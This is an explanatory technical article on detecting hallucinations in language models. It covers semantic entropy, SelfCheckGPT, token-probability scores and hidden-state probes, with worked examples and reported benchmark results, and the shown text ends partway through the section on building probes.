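# Combining semantic entropy and other black-box signals with a model's internal features to detect hallucinations

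## What a hallucination detector measures and what access it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write fluently even when what they write is false. A hallucination is content in a model's answer that is false or unsupported by the source supplied with the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem partly to grading, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score.

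A hallucination detector gives each answer a risk score that should be high when the answer is wrong. Some detectors check the claim against a database or the web. Often there is no suitable source or no time to check, so other detectors measure signals that tend to accompany error, such as disagreement among repeated answers, low probabilities, or a pattern in the model's internal numbers. These signals don't measure falsehood directly, and their association with it can be weak. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) computed 46 such scores on four benchmarks with three small, older open models. They found that the association with hallucination varied widely across tasks and was often weak.

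### Kinds of wrong answer

The word "hallucination" originally meant text with no grounding in the model's input. As models became more capable, researchers extended it to cover factual errors, a shift that *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces. Surveys now tend to divide hallucinations into types. For example, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with what the user supplied.

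An answer can be factually correct without being consistent with the model's source or training data, and vice versa. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics in the wrong place and asks where, according to the document, they took place. A model that replies "Paris" is factually correct but unfaithful to the document. In the second, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. That answer is out of date, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. The wider definition, which does count such errors, is more practical for someone building a detector, because users gain little from learning that the training data was wrong too, and outsiders can seldom search that data.

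The most useful way to divide false answers is by whether they change when the model gets the same question again. A confabulation is a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this sense of the term, with the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given the same prompt, a model sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the true date is in autumn.

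A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats with the same meaning each time. Farquhar and colleagues attribute these errors to causes such as misconceptions in the training data or systematic failures of reasoning, and do not claim to detect them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took the model's most likely answer, sampled 15 more at moderate randomness, and called an error consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Under this strict rule, a wrong answer that turns up 15 times out of 16 counts as inconsistent. A higher randomness setting would make more errors count as inconsistent, so the boundary is partly a convention.

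Tan and colleagues then counted both types of error across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As models grew, inconsistent errors fell sharply, while consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for current ones. If it does, a growing share of the errors in better models are consistent ones, which asking the question again cannot expose.

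Answers that misreport a supplied document can fall on either side of this division. Resampling catches the error if the model misreports the document differently each time, but not if it repeats the same mistake. To catch a repeated mistake, a detector needs another signal, such as a comparison of the answer with the document or a measure of how much the model drew on the document while writing.

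### How a model writes an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or word-piece of about three or four characters. Before adding each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, where the model might assign "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token.

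Because the model draws each token according to its probability, the same question can produce different answers. Over ten runs, "raise", with a probability of 0.6, would come up about six times, and "cut", with a probability of 0.3, about three. Someone who cannot see these probabilities can therefore estimate them roughly by asking the question repeatedly and counting the answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws less likely tokens; near zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time.

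A token probability is the probability the model assigned to a token it generated. Multiplying these probabilities across an answer gives the probability of the whole sequence, so three tokens at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 give about 0.43. Longer answers get smaller products just because they are longer, so detectors often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The model also splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" for the capital of France. A low sequence probability can therefore come from uncertainty about the fact or just from having several ways to phrase it.

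The probabilities come out of a stack of processing steps called layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds an adjustment to it. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is a hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

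The attention part carries information between positions by blending the hidden states of the current and earlier tokens. An attention weight is one token's share of that blend. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, then rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

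A model computes its next-token probabilities from its final hidden state, so the hidden state must hold at least as much information as the probabilities do, and probably more. This information is harder to extract because a hidden state typically has thousands of unlabeled entries, while a token probability is a single number with an obvious meaning. A detector usually has to learn from examples which combinations of entries go with wrong answers. A probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input, does this.

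### Three levels of access

The signals a detector can compute depend on what the model's operator reveals. Black-box signals, such as agreement among several answers to one question or the model's stated confidence, use only the text the model returns. Gray-box signals use token probabilities. White-box features are quantities from inside the model, such as hidden states or attention weights.

Black-box signals work with any chat model. Gray-box signals also need the API, the interface through which outside programs call the model, to return token probabilities, and that access can change. Farquhar and colleagues could not get token probabilities for GPT-4 when they ran their experiments, but OpenAI had begun to expose them by the time the paper appeared. White-box features are available only to people who run the model themselves, either because its weights are public or because they own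 it. People with the weights can also score old answers. Agnimo and colleagues did this by feeding stored responses back through the models that generated them and reading off the probability of each token.

The detectors that need the least access to a model often take the most compute to run. A detector that compares repeated answers needs the model to generate each of them, whereas the model already computes token probabilities and hidden states while producing the original answer.

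Papers use different names for these access levels, which can mislead readers. The terms above match those in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares detectors from all three levels. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python toolkit, uqlm, that labels token-probability scores "white-box", and *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) uses the same label for them. Agnimo and colleagues use "white-box" for both token probabilities and hidden states.

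| Signal | Li and colleagues, OpenHalDet | Bouchard and colleagues, uqlm | Agnimo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answer texts | black-box | black-box | black-box |
| Token probabilities | gray-box | white-box | white-box |
| Hidden states, attention weights | white-box | no such category | white-box |
| Semantic entropy | gray-box | black-box or white-box, by version | white-box |

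The claim that "white-box scores beat black-box scores" may come from an experiment that used no hidden states, so readers should check which meaning of "white-box" applies.

Semantic entropy, in the last row, measures the spread of sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. It changes column depending on which of its two versions is used. One weights each group by the sequence probabilities of its answers, so it needs gray-box access. The other, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete, counts the answers in each group and needs only their text. They found that the two perform about equally well.

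### Scoring the detector itself

Suppose a detector has scored five answers that a human has already checked for correctness. The two wrong answers got 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right ones got 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing every wrong answer with every right one gives six pairs. A pair is in the correct order if the wrong answer has the higher score, which is true of every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, or about 0.83.

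That figure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give wrong answers lower risk scores than right ones.

The curve in the name comes from varying the threshold above which the detector flags an answer. The true-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct answers it flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example flags the answers scored 0.9 and 0.6, for a true-positive rate of one half and a false-positive rate of one third. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the second wrong answer without adding another false alarm. Raising it to 0.7 instead removes the false alarm but still misses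 the second wrong answer. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold gives the curve, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common errors are. But it averages over the wrong answers in the test set, so if few of them are consistent errors, it will overstate the performance of a detector that cannot detect such errors.

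### Why anyone mixes signals

Tan and colleagues measured this effect on four open models and two question sets. Semantic entropy scored an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent, and between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were consistent. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the scores were 0.88 and 0.46. If both groups of wrong answers are compared with the same right answers, the same detector would score 0.84 overall if one error in ten were consistent, and 0.67 if half were.

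Probes on hidden states did better on the consistent errors, at 0.75 to 0.86, but they had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the same dataset. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its scores on consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, so it isn't affected by this kind of mismatch between training and test data.

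The best predictors change again when hallucination means being unfaithful to a source. Agnimo and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that human annotators checked against supplied passages. For Llama-2-13B, answer length predicted hallucination best, with an AUROC of 0.75, ahead of all 46 of their estimators. The next best predictor was a score computed from attention weights, at 0.69. For Mistral-7B on the same task, scores based on token probabilities were among the best.

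A hybrid detector combines signals from at least two of the three access levels, because one signal may catch errors that another misses. But averaging a good signal with one that gives consistent errors lower risk scores than correct answers will make the good one less accurate, and a signal that works well alone may repeat information the others already supply. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested for that overlap by adding hidden states to a detector built from everything available without internal access, including the text, the token probabilities and the agreement among samples. AUROC rose by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions but only about 0.004 on a task where the model had to recall identifiers from a security catalogue, even though hidden states alone did better on the recall task than on the multiple-choice one.

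## Sampling the model again and measuring disagreement

A model that lacks a firm answer to a question tends to give different answers when asked again. Two methods turn this disagreement into a risk score. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings. SelfCheckGPT checks each sentence of one answer against the other answers. In their basic forms, both methods need only the model's text output and no labelled examples.

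### Computing semantic entropy

First, the detector samples N answers to the same question from the model at a temperature above zero. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1. They sampled one more at temperature 0.1 as the model's best answer and marked that one right or wrong.

Next, the detector groups the answers by meaning. Two answers share a group only if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" therefore go in the same group. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but they go in separate groups because someone born in France may not have been born in Lyon. A language model judges entailment, reading each answer together with the question because a one-word answer like "Paris" is not a complete claim.

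Comparing every pair of the ten answers would mean testing 45 pairs, each in both directions. Farquhar and colleagues instead compare each new answer with one member of each existing group, and start a new group if none matches. For groups of six, three and one, this means testing between 12 and 22 pairs, depending on the order of the answers.

Finally, the detector computes the entropy of the groups:

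$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of group $k$. In the discrete version, this is the number of answers in the group divided by N.

Suppose ten answers to a question about someone's birthplace split into six for Lyon, three for Paris and one for Marseille. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three terms of the sum are 0.3065, 0.3612 and 0.2303. The semantic entropy is therefore 0.898 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.303, which occurs when all ten mean different things. Dividing 0.898 by 2.303 gives a normalised entropy of 0.39, and subtracting that from 1 gives a normalised confidence of 0.61.

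This confidence is not the probability that the answer is right, and it is close to Lyon's share of 0.6 only by coincidence. If the answers had split five each between two cities, normalised confidence would be 0.70, even though neither city would have as large a share as Lyon does here.

The likelihood-weighted version replaces the counts with sequence probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of each distinct text in a group, then divides by the total across groups so that the shares sum to 1. The division is necessary because length-normalised probabilities can add up to more than 1. Suppose all ten answers have different wording, and their length-normalised probabilities are 0.8 for each Lyon answer, 0.5 for each Paris answer and 0.3 for the Marseille answer. The group totals are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which become shares of 0.73, 0.23 and 0.05 after rounding. The entropy falls to 0.71 nats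 because the model gave its Lyon answers higher probabilities.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced the method, used a different formula. It took a plain average of $-\ln p_k$ over the groups, so a group with one answer counted as much as a group with six. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that average is 1.34 rather than 0.898, so thresholds from the 2023 version don't apply to later versions.

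### Why unanimous answers score zero

If all ten answers fall into one group, that group's share is 1 and the semantic entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. The formula doesn't measure whether answers are true, so ten repetitions of the same false birthday score zero, just as ten matching correct answers do.

Zero is the lowest possible semantic entropy, because each share lies between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is never positive and no term of the sum can be negative. A consistent error scores zero, so any threshold that flags it will flag every other question too. Correct answers sometimes come with a little disagreement, and they then score as riskier than consistent errors. This helps explain why Tan and colleagues measured some AUROCs below 0.5 for semantic entropy on such errors.

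Weighting the answers by likelihood does not help if they all fall into one group, because dividing the group's total by itself gives 1, however low the probability the model assigned to them. That step discards information that might have exposed the error. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) treats token-level confidence as a separate signal because a model can repeat a wrong answer while assigning it a low probability.

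### Checking one answer sentence by sentence

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, introduced, starts from the answer that the user will see. The detector draws N further answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with all of them. Four of its five variants compute some measure of disagreement between the sentence and each sample, then average it:

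$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d(r_i, S^n)$$

Here $r_i$ is sentence $i$ of the original answer, $S^n$ is the $n$th sample, and $d$ runs from 0 for agreement to 1 for disagreement. The variants differ in how they obtain $d$:

- **BERTScore** is a similarity measure that compares the vectors a language model computes for the words of two sentences. The detector finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to $r_i$ and subtracts the similarity from 1.
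- **Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A separate model answers them once from the original answer and once from each sample, and $d$ is 1 where the two choices differ. The detector averages over the questions as well as the samples.
- **Entailment** uses a model that judges whether a sample supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The detector ignores "neither" and rescales the other two. If the model gives support 0.1, contradiction 0.3 and neither 0.6, then $d$ is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. A sample that barely touches on the sentence can therefore still raise its score.
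- **Prompting** asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With 14 noes, five yeses and one unusable reply, the score is 14.5 / 20, or 0.725.

The remaining variant, based on n-grams (runs of n consecutive words), pools the samples with the original answer and counts how often each word occurs, instead of comparing the samples one at a time. Its most successful form scores a sentence by the negative logarithm of its rarest word's frequency. A name that appears once in 2,000 words scores about 7.6, so scores can exceed 1. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, extends this by combining the counts of words with nearly the same meaning.

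Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score. In the birthplace example, the score is 0.898 whether the user received Lyon or Marseille. SelfCheckGPT scores each answer separately, so with an ideal support check and ten fresh samples split the same way, Lyon would score 0.4 and Marseille 0.9. The difference matters most when the user gets an unusual answer. If nine of the ten samples agree with each other but not with the answer the user received, semantic entropy is low at 0.33, while SelfCheckGPT gives that answer at least 0.9.

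However, SelfCheckGPT also misses errors that the model repeats across samples. If every sample contains the same false sentence, an ideal support check would give that sentence a score of zero because the samples don't disagree.

### What the founding experiments found

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four open models from the OPT family, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. With ten samples per question, the largest model's semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups of answers with the same meaning did nearly as well on TriviaQA, at 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model's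 sampled answers had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators judged all 1,908 sentences and found that 73% contained something false. For each passage, the team drew 20 more samples at temperature 1. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is not comparable with AUROC because random guessing scores 0.73 (the share of false sentences) instead of 0.5. They also compared each passage's average score with its average human rating.

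| Method | Finding false sentences (chance = 0.73) | Correlation with human ratings of passages |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3's lowest token probability in each sentence | 0.88 | 0.58 |

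The prompting and entailment variants clearly beat GPT-3's own token probabilities. The three simpler variants did not beat them at finding false sentences, so the benefit depends on a good comparison method as well as on resampling. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the prompting variant's correlation from 0.78 to 0.86, so it is better to check against a trustworthy source, where one exists, than against the model's own samples.

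The 2024 *Nature* study by Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question datasets, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. The team withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. GPT-4 graded the answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state.

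These averages include consistent errors, so the AUROC of semantic entropy on confabulations alone was probably higher. The models tested are now several generations old, and some later tests have been less favourable. *BEACON* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, reports 0.60 for semantic entropy on its own test set.

### How many samples, and at what temperature

With too few samples, a model whose answers vary can look consistent. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%. The chance that the rarer answer never appears is 33% with five samples, 11% with ten and 1% with 20. When it doesn't appear, discrete semantic entropy is zero instead of the true value of 0.50 nats. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) corrects for this bias by estimating the total probability of meanings that have not appeared yet. The correction helps most with very few samples.

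The benefit of extra samples shrinks quickly. When Manakul and colleagues cut the prompting variant from 20 samples to four, its correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that fewer than 20 samples are often enough for semantic entropy.

*HalluScan* (2026) and *Evaluating Escalation Signals* divide the entropy by the logarithm of the sample count. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* does this to make scores comparable across sample counts, but the division only gives the scores the same maximum. A split of 60%, 30% and 10% gives a normalised entropy of 0.39 with ten samples and 0.30 with 20. Anyone who changes the sample count should therefore reset the alarm threshold.

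Temperature also changes the score. For a one-token answer with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59. A very low temperature hides disagreement, and a very high one produces errors that the model would seldom make in normal use. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the sampling settings.

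### Deciding which answers mean the same

The grouping step can separate answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that don't. If ten answers agree but the entailment model misclassifies one paraphrase, they split into groups of nine and one, and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues describe a real case in which Llama 2 correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998. Some of its samples gave the full date and others only the year. Because a year does not entail a particular day, the detector put them in separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation. Merging answers that differ in one important detail hides a confabulation.

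Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to recognise entailment. They checked it against 300 hand-labelled cases, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters. The rule for accepting entailment can vary even with the same model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in each direction, while *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) accepts entailment whenever it is the most likely of the three labels. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the threshold and the choice of entailment model can both change results significantly.

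An approach that takes less compute converts each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose vectors point in similar directions. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) does this with a multilingual embedding model and a similarity threshold of 0.75, so the same method works for many languages. *Credal Large Language Models* uses a threshold of 0.8 in one of its two versions of semantic entropy. This approach can group answers that have similar wording but differ factually. For example, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" differ by one letter, but sotorasib targets only G12C. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) addresses this by training the embedding to separate wrong answers from right ones, which gives more weight to the words that carry the factual claim.

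Other variants, such as kernel language entropy, use degrees of similarity instead of groups. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) distinguishes kernel language entropy from its own approach for this reason. Kernel language entropy builds a table of similarities between every pair of answers, called a kernel. It divides the table by N and computes the von Neumann entropy, $-\sum \lambda \ln \lambda$, where the $\lambda$ values are the resulting table's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how the answers cluster). If every similarity is exactly 0 or 1, the eigenvalues equal the group shares and the result is ordinary discrete semantic entropy.

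The score changes gradually with similarity. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$, so unrelated answers score 0.69 and identical ones 0. If one answer gives a full date and the other only the year, their similarity might be 0.8, which gives a score of 0.33. Hard grouping would score the pair either 0 or 0.69.

Nearest-neighbour variants instead measure how close each answer is to the answers most like it. Semantic density, one of the scores that Agnimo and colleagues tested, measures how closely the samples cluster around the model's most likely answer, weighting them by probability. Like SelfCheckGPT, it scores a single answer. None of these variants detects consistent errors, because identical answers have the highest possible similarity whether they are right or wrong.

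### Splitting long answers into claims

Two biographies of the same person can agree on every fact and still fail the entailment test, because one mentions her education and the other her family. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split long answers into separate claims and score each one:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the text.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
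3. The original model answers each question three times, without seeing the claim.
4. The detector computes semantic entropy over the three new answers plus the original claim, then averages the result over the six questions.

The calculation includes the original claim so that the score stays tied to what the model first wrote. The grouping rule is also looser, counting two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. If more than half of the replies to a question amount to "unknown" or "not available", the detector assigns the maximum entropy.

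The team tried this on 21 biographies by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either of two methods that asked GPT-4 whether its claims were true. Most of its errors came from poorly chosen questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because six questions with three answers each require 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in the set.

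SelfCheckGPT avoids the question-writing step by working with whole sentences, but a sentence can mix true and false statements. Its prompting variant also takes a lot of compute, since checking an average passage of eight sentences against 20 samples requires 160 separate judgements. The entailment variant makes as many judgements but uses a much smaller model, and it performs almost as well.

### Reducing the cost

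Even for short answers, five to ten extra samples add roughly five to ten times the compute needed to generate the original. The model can produce them in parallel, so latency need not grow as much. The entailment checks add little compute if a small model performs them. Semantic entropy probes avoid resampling by predicting the entropy from a hidden state, but they need white-box access.

Another way to reduce the number of samples is to stop once the answer is clear. Ciosek and colleagues treat the true share of answers with each meaning as unknown and update a probability distribution over these shares after each sample. Suppose a question has three possible meanings and every set of shares is equally likely at the start. The expected entropy is 0.83 nats before any sampling, 0.63 after five unanimous answers and 0.47 after ten. The discrete formula gives zero in both unanimous cases,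 although ten agreeing answers are stronger evidence than five. Sampling stops when the variance of the entropy estimate falls below a chosen limit.

The method also uses sequence probabilities. If one sampled text has a probability of 0.9, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9, so the estimate can be useful after a single sample. Ciosek and colleagues first reported that the method needs 59% of the samples earlier estimators need to reach the same AUROC. The figure in the published abstract of *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* is 53%.

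*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a way of searching for different meanings. To find the words that matter most to an answer, the detector removes each word in turn and measures how much the meaning changes. It then replaces an important word with one of the model's next most likely choices and lets the model finish the sentence. Because this forces the model towards unlikely answers, each new answer is weighted by the probability of the replacement word. The approach builds on *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), which also steers generation towards different meanings but uses a fixed number of samples.

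Sun and colleagues tested three open models on four question sets. Averaging their AUROCs over the 12 combinations gives:

| Method | Two samples per question | Five samples per question |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Semantically diverse generation, fixed number of samples | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Adaptive sampling | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The adaptive method's sample counts are averages because it takes fewer samples for easy questions and more for hard ones. With an average of two samples, it matches ordinary semantic entropy with five, which fits the claim of about 50% fewer samples at low budgets. The paper's headline gain of 12.6% at two samples is relative to the fixed-number method and amounts to 0.09 in AUROC. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, removing the steered search lowered the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.823, compared with 0.759 for ordinary semantic entropy, so most of the gain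 did not depend on the search.

Both adaptive methods need token probabilities, and the steered search must also make the model continue from an altered answer, which many chat APIs do not allow. Sun and colleagues' labelling may also inflate the scores of any detector that measures disagreement. They sampled three answers to each question and counted the question as hallucinated if any of them contradicted the reference. When a model's answers conflict, at least one is usually wrong, so disagreement among the three almost guarantees that the question is labelled as hallucinated.

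## Reading token probabilities and hidden states

A detector that reads token probabilities or hidden states can usually work from a single answer, without resampling. Token probabilities can go straight into a fixed formula, but hidden states usually need a trained probe. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on how closely its training examples resemble the answers it will score.

### Scores from token probabilities

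Suppose a model answers the birthplace question with four tokens: "Born", "in", "Lyon" and a full stop. The API returns the three most likely tokens at each position, and the model picks the most likely one each time.

| Token | Three highest probabilities | Entropy of the three (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "Born" | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.39 |
| "in" | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.23 |
| "Lyon" | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.97 |
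| full stop | 0.99, 0.006, 0.004 | 0.06 |

Writing $p_t$ for the probability of the $t$th token and $T$ for the number of tokens, the common scores are:

- **Length-normalised probability**, $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{1/T}$. The product here is 0.339, and its fourth root is 0.76.
- **Perplexity**, $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t\right)$, which is 1.31.
- **Lowest token probability**, $\min_t p_t$, which is 0.40.
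- **Top-k entropy**, $-\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \ln q_i$, where the $q_i$ are the k highest probabilities at one position, rescaled to sum to 1. For "Lyon", 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.97 out of a possible ln 3, or 1.10. A detector can average the entropies over the answer (0.42) or take the largest (0.97).

Perplexity is the reciprocal of length-normalised probability, so the two always have the same AUROC. Some papers leave out the exponential. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for example, defines perplexity as the average of $-\ln p_t$, which would be 0.27 here. This doesn't change the ranking of answers, but an alarm threshold chosen for one version can't be used with the other.

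Averages hide a doubtful word in a long answer. If the answer containing "Lyon" had ten more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the length-normalised probability would rise from 0.76 to 0.92 while the lowest token probability stayed at 0.40. However, one unusual but harmless choice of wording also lowers the minimum. Chen and colleagues found that perplexity beat their other scores on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, and did poorly on two question sets with longer answers.

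One remedy is to score only the words that state the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer freely, then used another language model to pick out the "exact answer tokens", such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, taking the lowest token score from these tokens alone raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But on Winobias, a test built around gender stereotypes, it lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.53.

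### The Calibrated Entropy Score

The Calibrated Entropy Score, from a JPMorganChase team, combines the average and the largest token entropy. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, first collect answers that a judge has marked correct and pool the entropies of all their tokens. Let $F(z)$ be the share of those entropies at or below $z$. The score for a new answer with average entropy $\bar{h}$ and largest entropy $h_{\max}$ is

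$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(\bar{h}) \cdot F(h_{\max})}$$

In the example above, $\bar{h}$ is 0.42 and $h_{\max}$ is 0.97. If 70% of the tokens in correct answers have an entropy of 0.42 or less and 96% have 0.97 or less, the score is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.96}$, or 0.82. A second version needs no judge because it pools the tokens of all answers, assuming that most are correct. The method is gray-box in the terms used here because it needs token probabilities, although the paper describes it as black-box.

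Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations, and ranked 17 methods. The judge-free version of the score had an average rank of 6.29, against 6.16 for the best method. Differences of less than about 2.8 ranks were not significant in their statistical test, so the score was statistically tied with semantic entropy and kernel language entropy, which both need several samples. This is the basis for the paper's claim that a single pass matches multi-sample methods.

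The tied methods are only modestly accurate. Averaged over the eight question sets, the judge-free score's AUROC was 0.66 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini. Discrete semantic entropy reached 0.65 and 0.62, well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy on other models and data. Plain perplexity, which needs no calibration, did nearly as well as the judge-free score, at 0.66 and 0.67. The team computed AUROC on the same answers that supplied the reference distribution, which could inflate the result for the version that uses a judge.

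The score is based on little data when an answer is shorter than about ten tokens. It also misses errors that the model makes with full confidence. If wrong and correct answers have the same distribution of token entropies, no test on those entropies can distinguish them.

### Building a probe

A probe replaces the fixed formula with weights learned from examples. To build one, a developer:

1. asks the model questions with known answers and labels each response right or wrong;
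2. runs each question and response through the model and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token;
3. rescales the entries of these vectors so that they all have a similar spread;
4. fits a logistic regression, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability that the answer is wrong.

The regression learns one weight per entry, $w$, and a constant, $b$:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

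With a three-entry hidden state of (1.0, −1.2, 0.5), weights of (0.8, −0.5, 0.2) and a constant of −0.4, the sum in the exponent is 1.1 and the probability is 0.75.

Real hidden states in models of this size have about 4,000 entries, often more than there are training examples. With so many weights to adjust, the regression can fit coincidences in the training set. Developers counter this with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) made the penalty 1,000 times stronger than a common default. The average AUROC rose from 0.889 to 0.921 for probes on the last layer and from 0.935 to 0.957 for probes on the best layer.

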